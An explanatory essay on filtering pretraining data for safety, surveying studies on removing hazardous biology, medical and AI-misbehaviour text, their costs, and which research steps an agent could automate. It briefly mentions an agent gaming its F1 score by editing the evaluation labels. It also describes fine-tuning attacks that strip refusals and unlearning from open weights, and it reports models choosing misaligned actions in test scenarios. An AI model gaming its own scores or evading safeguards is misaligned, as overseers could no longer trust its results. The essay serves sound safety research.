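# Automating research on pretraining data filtering for safety

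## What pretraining data filtering is and which part of the research could be automated

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a language model's training corpus before training starts. Developers have for years filtered out spam, duplicates and garbled pages because a model trained without them performs better for the same budget. Filtering for safety uses many of the same tools, but the developer removes a document because of what a model might learn from it, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and hopes to lose little else. The filter is the whole rule for deciding what to remove, including the labelled examples, the classifier that the developer trains on them, and the score above which the developer removes a document.

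### Where a model gets its knowledge

A language model acquires most of what it can recall in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Pretraining Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, took 23.8 trillion tokens and 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia processors, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Midtraining follows, a short last stage on higher-quality data that some researchers call annealing. Reflection reports midtraining runs of 69 and 25 hours. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant.

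Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model on example answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training".

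Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove the harmful knowledge. Someone who finds the right phrasing can still get at it, and someone with the model's weights can train the refusal away. Unlearning, a further round of training meant to erase a subject, has a poor record. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post from Anthropic's alignment team, notes that existing unlearning methods struggle to eliminate harmful content without damaging other abilities. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtering the pretraining corpus holds up better.

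The clearest public demonstration is *Deep Ignorance*, a project that the non-profit research group EleutherAI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained from scratch several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the filtering, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background biology that a weapons-maker would need. The best filters brought the score close to random guessing. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it approaches a hazardous subject, returned to the unfiltered level after a little tampering. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia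 text with no hazardous biology in it was enough to break the post-training safeguards.

Advocates sometimes overstate the case for filtering. An attacker with enough good data can still teach a filtered model the missing capability, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is right that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". EleutherAI claims only tamper-resistance, meaning that restoring the knowledge takes more training. Tamper-resistance can evidently be increased, since Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model of one billion parameters needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one when they also actively suppressed the subject during pretraining. Filtering also does little about information that arrives from outside, which is a serious weakness for a model with web search. When EleutherAI put the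 relevant abstract in the prompt, its filtered models scored close to the unfiltered model.

### What developers want to remove

The most studied filtering target is hazardous technical knowledge, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and sometimes cyberattacks. The developer wants the model not to know this material. Researchers call the subject the model should not learn the "forget domain", and everything it should still learn the "retain domain". The two are closely related, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive CBRN filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Because experiments with real weapons material are hard to run and even harder to publish, many researchers filter a harmless stand-in domain instead. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content in *Shaping capabilities with token-level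 data filtering*.

Filtering has also spread to models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that it has been the preferred safeguard for these models. The paper cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Genome databases usually record which organism each sequence came from, but web pages have no such label, so most of the work in filtering text is classifying the documents.

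Toxic text, such as abuse and slurs, is the older filtering target. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. Developers' goals are less clear for toxicity than for weapons, because a model that has never seen an insult cannot recognise one, as a moderation tool must. EleutherAI lists, as a question for discussion, why filtering seems to work for biological risk but not for toxicity.

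The newest filtering target is text about AI systems misbehaving. Chen and colleagues propose removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its overseers, sabotage work or game the measure of its success, along with documents that encourage such conduct, because a model trained without this text might be less capable of misbehaving and might also be less inclined to. The two effects need different tests. A quiz can test whether a model has learned a tactic, much as WMDP-Bio does for biology, but testing inclination requires observing how the model acts, which is harder with a small model that can barely act.

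### Two loops, one of them already automatic

Once a filter exists, applying it takes almost no human work. In this curation loop, a classifier scores every document in the corpus, a program drops those above the threshold, and the model trains on the rest. EleutherAI ran the loop over more than 400 million documents for less than 1% of the computation of the training run, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small classifier to check the flagged ones. It used a large language model only beforehand, to write some of the classifier's training examples. The loop leaves no work for a more capable AI to take over, though one might make it slightly cheaper to run.

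Researchers develop a filter in a loop. They decide what counts as harmful, gather labelled examples, choose a classifier and a threshold, train a model on the filtered corpus, test it on the forget domain and the retain domain, and then revise whatever looks wrong. A research agent, which is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help, would take over this loop. Such agents have already produced some results in related kinds of data research.

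Reflection's unusually detailed account of its quality filters gives some idea of how much of the research loop calls for judgement. For each kind of web page, a program listed candidate rules, each built from one or two conditions on properties of the document, and computed how much each rule would raise average quality per token removed. The team then inspected the documents that the leading candidates would remove and keep. Sometimes it adjusted a threshold or chose a rule that was not at the top of the ranking. It applied the chosen rule and repeated the process until further removal was no longer worthwhile. Listing and scoring the rules is arithmetic, and a language model with a handwritten prompt produced the quality scores. The remaining work is reading samples and noticing when a high-ranking rule would have silly results, which current language models can plausibly do. Deciding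 which subjects a model should be ignorant of calls for a different kind of judgement, but a developer rarely has to make that decision.

### Why the research loop is slow

A developer can measure a classifier's errors in minutes by running it on a few thousand labelled documents, but can measure the filter's effect on a model only after training the model. This delay matters because the classifier's errors may not reliably predict the filter's effect. The most instructive evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues.

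They built six classifiers for CBRN text and scored them on labelled test documents that language models had written. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, came first at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team used the small model for the full scan and tried Sonnet as a second step after it. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

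The filter that included Sonnet failed, as the resulting models did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained without filtering. The small classifier worked on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to grade the classifiers. The F1 scores gave no sign of the problem, and an agent that optimised F1 alone would quickly have moved towards the worse filter.

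The research loop also has to detect small effects, even when a filter works. The successful filter lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. With four answer options, guessing yields 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. The filter removed 2.9 of those points, which is the 33% reduction reported in the post's summary. The drop is well outside the 0.4-point margin of error on each accuracy, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove.

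In Reflection's work on quality, the classifier that agreed best with quality judgements on labelled documents also gave the best result in training. A pipeline with a widely used open-source classifier would have needed 1.35 times the compute to match the loss of Reflection's model, the standard measure of prediction error. Two differences probably help explain why classifier scores were a better guide here than in the Anthropic case. Reflection graded its classifiers partly on a natural sample of web pages, while Chen and colleagues had only synthetic documents. Better text also lowers a model's loss on text in general, which can be measured even in a fairly small model, whereas small models rarely have any knowledge of nerve agents. Reflection still used the training experiment as its primary test and the classifier scores as support.

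Reflection could do this because it did not train the full model each time. It tested every change to its data mixture on a series of proxy models, which are small models trained with little compute to predict what will happen in a large one. The proxies ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), compared with 23 billion in Beam itself. Proxies below 0.5 billion gave little signal, and the team treated any change in compute efficiency under 5% as noise. A safety filter could be tested the same way, but it is unclear whether a proxy small enough to train quickly would learn enough hazardous material for the effect of removing it to be measurable.

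Researchers cannot yet calculate the answer without doing the training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that research has not established which training content leads to which capabilities. Chen and colleagues name influence functions as one possible shortcut but leave them to future work. These functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour.

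### What developers disclose

In August 2025 EleutherAI complained that some developers reported filtering their data for safety, but none described the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model. This is still true of most reports published since.

OpenAI's open-weight models are the usual example. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. That is a large intervention in the retain domain, but neither document includes a comparison with a model trained without it. The likely reason is the compute a second training run would need, since training the larger model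 once took 2.1 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 processor).

Meta has also said little about the filtering behind Muse Spark, its April 2026 model. In the launch announcement, Meta credits the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to pretraining data filtering, post-training and product guardrails. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions data filtering as the first layer of protection but gives no details. The chapter on chemical and biological safeguards in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has pages of refusal rates, including 98% on one biosecurity benchmark, but doesn't describe the filter.

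Refusal rates are the wrong evidence for whether a filter works, because post-training alone can produce them. Capability results are more direct evidence, and they are not encouraging. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 88.7%, and Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. The version Meta tested had presumably gone through the same filtered pretraining. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, nobody outside Meta can tell how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed, but the model still had a lot of it.

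Reflection's Beam report, from November 2026, is the most striking case because it gives little detail on safety filtering but is open about everything else. Reflection publishes the number of tokens left after each quality-filtering step, separately for mathematics, code, science and general English pages. The steps after deduplication cut the total from 52.7 trillion to 9.7 trillion. The report's single paragraph on safety filtering covers personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It gives no threshold, share removed or measured effect, and Reflection defers "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training data. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared and about twice the reference score for human experts. Reflection judges that Beam adds no material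 risk beyond comparable open models. That may well be right, but the comparable models may be risky too.

The summaries of training content that companies publish for models on the European market give little detail about filtering. The form for these summaries has a field for the removal of illegal content. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the entry is one sentence that mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark, has two similar sentences. Much of what a biosecurity filter would catch is lawful scientific literature, so even a full answer in that field could leave out such a filter.

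EleutherAI attributes companies' silence about how they filter pretraining data to commercial competition and fear of copyright suits, and adds that few outside those companies can afford to study pretraining. A research agent working on safety filters outside a large developer therefore has few studies to build on that report both a method and its measured effect. Even the Anthropic study among them gives its main result only for "a medium model size", with no parameter count.

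## Building the filter: labels, classifiers and thresholds

Two public filters are documented in enough detail for a reader to follow each one from the first labelled example to the trained model. EleutherAI removed whole documents about hazardous biology, and Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine.

### A blocklist with a classifier behind it

EleutherAI took its labels from the makers of WMDP-Bio, who had collected 24,453 papers as hazardous (including the sources for the test's questions) and 66,360 papers on general biology. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from the 15,231 hazardous papers that the team had assigned to training. The same model then checked that each term indicated biological risk by itself. To remove terms that were about as common in ordinary biology, the team kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences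 in hazardous papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

A program searched all 409.9 million pretraining documents and flagged the 8.42% that contained two or more blocklist terms. The "strong" filter removes every flagged document without using a classifier. The blocklist includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a news article about vaccine policy could easily contain two such terms.

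The weaker filters send flagged documents to ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team fine-tuned to tell hazardous biology from everything else. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The team also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. The full training set contained 198,184 documents.

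The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. EleutherAI set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes any document the classifier rates at least about 1% likely to be hazardous. This setting removed 4.96% of midtraining documents, compared with 9.36% for the blocklist alone. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents.

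EleutherAI tested the blocklist alone and the blocklist with the classifier in all four combinations across pretraining and midtraining. Average accuracy on two versions of WMDP-Bio fell from 39.7% without filtering to between 29.9% and 31.0%. The blocklist alone gave the lowest score. Using the classifier in both stages gave a score 0.6 points higher than that and raised the average of four general benchmarks by 1.8 points, though more than half of that gain came from a single benchmark. Each filter had only one training run, so differences this small may be noise. Results for the model filtered at 0.5 would have been more informative, because its filter removed about a ninth as much pretraining text, but EleutherAI left that model out of its main tests.

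Filtering took a much smaller share of training compute when measured in arithmetic than in processor time. EleutherAI estimates that building and applying the two-stage filter took 0.83% of the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. It also reports that the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 H100-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that one training run took. The two figures are compatible if the processors were mostly idle during filtering. Scanning the documents took only about 0.25% of the training arithmetic, and most of the rest of that 0.83% went to the language models that labelled and rewrote examples. Spread over 2,880 hours, the scan used the processors at little more than 1% of the speed they sustained in training. EleutherAI does not explain this, but slow loading of text is a likely cause, and better engineering could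 probably remove much of the delay. A researcher who rents processors by the hour would still have paid 18% as much for the filtering run as for the training run. Changing the threshold afterwards takes almost no compute if the scores have been saved, but a new classifier needs a new scan.

### What a threshold costs when hazardous text is rare

The F1 score that Chen and colleagues used is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of removed documents that really are hazardous, and recall, the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes:

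F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Precision is easy to misread because it also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the text the classifier scores.

EleutherAI's blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision on its test documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues cite these figures in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to explain why the filter removed over 8% of the training data. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. The 75,000 web documents are a better guide to the blocklist's precision. Llama judged about 11% of them hazardous, so nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless. Hazardous text would then make up about 1% of the corpus. The classifier removed a similar share, 0.94%, at a threshold of 0.5,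 although it was trained partly on the same labels.

The 98% figure probably overstates recall on web text. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in the test set, so the set contained no hazardous web pages that avoid the listed terms.

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 1%, or 4 million, are hazardous. The table shows a hypothetical classifier at three thresholds. I chose the lowest threshold so that it removes about as much as EleutherAI's blocklist.

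| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | F1 on this corpus | F1 on a test set that is half hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 1.6 million | 0.4 million | 86% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 0.4 million | 4.0 million | 48% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Low | 98% | 7.5% | 0.08 million | 29.7 million | 12% | 0.21 | 0.95 |

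Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about three harmless documents for each extra hazardous one, and lowering it from middle to low removes about 80. F1 is highest at the low threshold on the balanced test set, but at the high threshold on the real corpus, where that threshold misses 1.6 million hazardous documents. Neither choice reflects safety priorities well, because F1 weights precision and recall equally, while a developer worried about weapons would accept losing many harmless web pages to catch one hazardous protocol.

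How many harmless pages a filter can acceptably remove depends on how much text the developer has to spare. EleutherAI had to repeat a little of its filtered data to match the unfiltered model's training length, and saw only small changes on general benchmarks. The loss may hurt performance more when a developer is limited by text rather than computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) studied quality filters and found that sufficiently large and well-trained models benefit even from nominally poor text, concluding that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". The harmless biology text that a safety filter removes by mistake is usually of higher quality than the text those filters remove.

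### Labelling tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop each document as a whole. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for pretraining, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping them would discard about as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave the medical text in other documents.

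Labelling single tokens by hand is impractical, so Rathi and Radford derived the labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's open Gemma 2 9B. They used an existing sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.

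The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features activated on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. This step captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the first rule might catch only "catheter". They chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at examples.

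Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on what comes after it as well as before it, so the classifier combines two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left, with a simple linear classifier on top. ModernBERT-Large, which EleutherAI had used, reached a test F1 of 0.812 on the token labels. The two-directional design reached 0.880 with far fewer parameters, and enlarging it to 224 million parameters raised the score to 0.894.

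Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a medical token. In loss masking, the model still receives the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model never receives it.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, they varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. They measured forgetting by loss on medical papers and side effects by loss on biology papers. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology papers. Token filtering also had an advantage in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on either kind of filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, but the token-filtered models were much worse than the document-filtered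 ones at open-ended medical questions.

Token filtering also left the models easier to control. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

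The filter has to be in place from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% unfiltered, the filter became roughly ten times less effective. A developer therefore can't save much by filtering only the midtraining data.

### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they randomly flipped some of its decisions and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on each version. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors did less additional harm once the rate was high.

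A developer who can accept losing more text can make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the text it targets. An aggressive filter still removes a larger share of medical text than of other text, and a big enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. At any given model size, though, the more aggressive filters in the experiments reduced performance on all subjects.

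Coarse labels were less of a problem than random errors. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, then gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens and at filtering. In another test, a small model labelled data for a larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed the small one that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier did worse than its smaller counterpart. These results matter for subjects without good autoencoder features, which may well include parts of weapons research.

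Shilov and colleagues accept that some hazardous text will get through the filter and try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. Text the classifier confidently labels hazardous can update only the reserved parameters. For text it confidently labels harmless, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

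The method works because unlabelled hazardous text tends to update the same parameters as labelled hazardous text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, they reduce the loss on both kinds of text, so they receive most of the updates from both. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were zeroed, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Data filtering with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

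A more realistic test used Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of tokens and the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. At the same level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters, including a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It had a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The largest model had 254 million parameters, too few to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the evidence is limited to differences in loss.

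In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep hazardous text in the training data and mark it. Their method, Token Inoculation, continues an existing model's pretraining on hazardous biology papers, with a special token before each sentence whose hazard score exceeds a threshold. Their threshold marked about 40% of this text. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The provider never supplies the token in deployment. On a 14-billion-parameter model, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. General knowledge accuracy fell from 79.7% to 74.2%.

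Token Inoculation assumes that nobody outside the company has the weights. It deliberately teaches the model the hazardous answers, so it can't replace filtering for an open-weight release.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material it must refuse. They varied how many of the hazardous answers in fine-tuning were correct, and the models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless virology. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford, whose token-filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues' experiment required a finer distinction. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.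 A model can learn to refuse a whole subject without knowing it, but that lack of knowledge makes it harder to refuse only the dangerous questions within virology, as biosecurity often requires.

### Fewer labels, or more rounds

A strong language model usually gives the best labels, but it is too expensive to run on every document. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of documents the model must rate by grouping similar ones into a tree of clusters. The algorithm starts at the top, samples some documents from a cluster and asks the model to rate them. If nearly all are good, it keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all are bad, it discards the whole cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and repeats the process on each part. The number of ratings depends on how many clusters the algorithm needs, which can be far smaller than the number of documents.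 Models of up to four billion parameters trained on the selected text did better on eight general benchmarks than models trained on a random sample.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues designed this method to filter for quality, where good and bad documents are both common, and it would need changes to filter for safety. If 1% of a corpus is hazardous, the top cluster is already 99% clean, so an algorithm that allows 1% impurity would keep everything at the first step. Allowing no impurity helps only if the sample is large, because a random sample of 100 documents from this corpus has a 37% chance of containing nothing hazardous. Running a blocklist first could make hazardous documents common enough among the flagged ones for the method to work, but nobody in this literature seems to have tried the combination.

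*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes filtering the corpus in repeated rounds. In each round, a developer trains a model, has it score the corpus against a written standard, and removes the text it rejects. The next model is trained on what remains. If every round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful text is left after n rounds. With p at 80%, two rounds would leave 4%.

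The formula assumes that each round is as good as the last at finding what earlier rounds missed, which is doubtful. The first round leaves behind the text that its model could not recognise, and a second model trained on nearly the same corpus will probably miss much of it too. Young acknowledges that returns may diminish, but points out that a second round that caught only half of the remainder would still raise the total removed from 80% to 90%. More rounds also remove more harmless text. If every round dropped 7.5% of the remaining harmless documents, as the low threshold in the table does, five rounds would drop about a third of them.

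It is also unclear whether a model trained on clean text can still recognise harmful text. Rathi and Radford's result on distinguishing medical text is mildly encouraging for broad subjects but discouraging for fine distinctions. Young also argues that people could audit the final corpus, since documents are easier to inspect than a model's internals. Such an audit is possible, but finding nothing hazardous in 3,000 randomly chosen documents would still be consistent with a hazardous share of about 0.1%, or 400,000 documents in a corpus of 400 million. Young could not pretrain models and ran no experiments, and asks others to test the proposal with a medium-sized model over five to ten rounds. A research agent could run this test if someone paid for the compute.

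### What an agent can improve against a quick score

Much of the work on these filters is changing something and checking a score. An agent could extend a blocklist, rewrite the labelling prompt, add training examples in new styles, or try a different classifier, and learn within minutes or hours whether agreement with the labels improved. EleutherAI did little tuning of its classifier, to avoid overfitting, and says that more might have helped. Rathi and Radford raised their classifier's score from 0.812 to 0.894 through five successive changes to its design, training text and size, most of which current agents could plausibly have found. Choosing the cut-offs for the autoencoder labels required reading highlighted passages and judging whether the highlighting made sense, which a language model can also do.

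The agent should not be allowed to change the labels used to score it, since it could then raise F1 by making the test easier. Even with fixed labels, a perfect score would be a bad sign. Rathi and Radford expected a good classifier to disagree with their noisy labels in places, because it had learned the underlying distinction better than the labels reflected it.

The larger problem is that F1 measures how well the classifier recognises a topic, while the developer cares about influence, or how much a text adds to the trained model's ability in the forget domain. Some medical text teaches a model only what it could infer from other sources, and some text with no obvious medical content may help it a great deal. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, where a classifier that looked for French documents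 would have found few to remove.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image-generation models still produced some unsafe images after training on data that supposedly contained none. To check whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, the researchers retrained on data filtered under stricter and different definitions of "safe". The models continued to produce them, so better labels alone would not have solved the problem.

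Rathi and Radford tested whether better classifiers make better filters. They took the six classifiers from their development sequence, set each threshold so that exactly 20% of tokens were flagged, and trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters on each filtered corpus. They measured each classifier's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random medical token above a random harmless one. Classifiers with higher AUROC generally produced models with higher loss on medical text for a given loss on other text. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it avoids some of the problems with F1.

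This is good evidence for using a quick score, but it covers a narrow case. All six classifiers labelled tokens, were trained on the same labels and dealt with one broad subject. The score was misleading when comparing token classifiers with a document classifier, which had a higher F1 (0.941) than any of them but was a worse filter. Chen and colleagues' top-scoring classifier also failed in training.

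The test data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Rathi and Radford took their test documents from the same web corpus that they filtered, while Chen and colleagues had only synthetic ones. An agent working on a filter should therefore be scored on a sample of the corpus being filtered, with enough hazardous documents added to measure recall. Precision should be calculated using the true share of hazardous documents in the corpus. The agent can then reasonably use that score to choose between similar classifiers, but it should run a new training test if it changes the labels or the unit of removal.

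## What a full test costs and what can stand in for it

The compute needed to train a model on filtered data limits how many filters a researcher can try. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) at Geodesic Research report their compute use in unusual detail. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Each model took about 20,000 H100-hours to train on about 550 billion tokens, including post-training.

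Four conditions therefore require about 80,000 H100-hours. On the group's cluster of 256 GPUs, one model takes a little over three days and four take 13 days. At the group's assumed rate of $1.75 per GPU-hour, one model costs $35,000 and four cost $140,000. A lab with a single eight-GPU machine would need more than three months to train one model.

A whole project costs more than the runs in its main comparison. EleutherAI did all its pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract. At Geodesic's hourly rate, that would pay for about 17 of EleutherAI's runs. EleutherAI may have paid a higher rate, but it also had to find out how long to train. It chose the training length at which its unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and spent the rest of the budget on filtering.

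Neither budget covered repeat runs. Geodesic trained one model per condition, and its error bars show only how much the scores vary with the wording of the prompt. Training three models per condition would have cost $420,000. Repeats matter because experiments on pretraining data are easy to get wrong. One of Geodesic's models, which had seen extra text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining, became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the share of that text in its training data had not changed. The group found no obvious configuration error and could not explain the result. Ruling out chance would have cost another $35,000 and taken three more days.

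### Pricing other runs

Training compute follows from two numbers, the parameters P and the training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. EleutherAI measured a total of 8.32 instead of six, mainly because its training run discarded intermediate results to save memory and then recomputed them. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, that comes to 3.14 × 10²² operations. Each processor sustained 558 trillion operations a second, which gives the 15,632 H100-hours that EleutherAI reports. Geodesic's figure is higher almost entirely because its processors sustained only 449 trillion operations a second.

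At EleutherAI's efficiency, a run takes about 4.1 H100-hours per billion parameters per billion tokens. The table uses this rate to estimate the cost of runs of several sizes, at $1.75 per H100-hour.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small proxy | 160 million | 1 billion | 0.7 | $1 |
| Small model, long run | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 4,200 | $7,400 |
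| EleutherAI's full run | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,600 | $27,400 |
| Midtraining only | 6.9 billion | 50 billion | 1,400 | $2,500 |
| Short continued pretraining | 6.9 billion | 1 billion | 28 | $50 |
| A model the size of Beam | 23 billion active | 23.8 trillion | 2.3 million | $4 million |

These estimates are rough and leave out the filter itself. Reflection's actual pretraining run for Beam took about 3.2 million processor-hours, and very small models often leave a processor partly idle.

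The easiest way to cut the cost of a test is to train a smaller model on fewer tokens. This makes the result somewhat less certain, because a small model may know too little about weapons for a filter to make a visible difference, and a large model may respond differently to filtering. The other substitutes keep the model large and save on training.

### Changing only the end of training

A researcher who changes only the last part of training can start every condition from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. In EleutherAI's recipe, midtraining is one eleventh of all tokens, so training ten midtraining variants from one checkpoint would take 1.8 times the compute of a single full run, compared with ten times for ten separate runs. If someone else has published the checkpoint, the ten variants take less compute than one full run. Geodesic's unfiltered baseline started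 from EleutherAI's checkpoint. The variants also share their early training, so random differences there can't explain a gap between them, although the result may hold only for that checkpoint.

The saving from sharing checkpoints shrinks quickly as the change begins earlier. If a researcher compares a run with no change to runs where the change begins at the start, after 20% and after 60% of pretraining, sharing checkpoints saves only a fifth of the tokens.

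To test late changes directly, Geodesic wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well, and others in which they behave badly. It added them throughout pretraining and midtraining (about 5.5 billion tokens), only in midtraining (about 500 million), or in a short stage of continued pretraining afterwards (500 million, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text). The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in two-option scenarios. The scores after post-training were measured without a system prompt, the standing instruction that sets an assistant's role.

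| Text added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AIs behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| | Continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| AIs behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| | Continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

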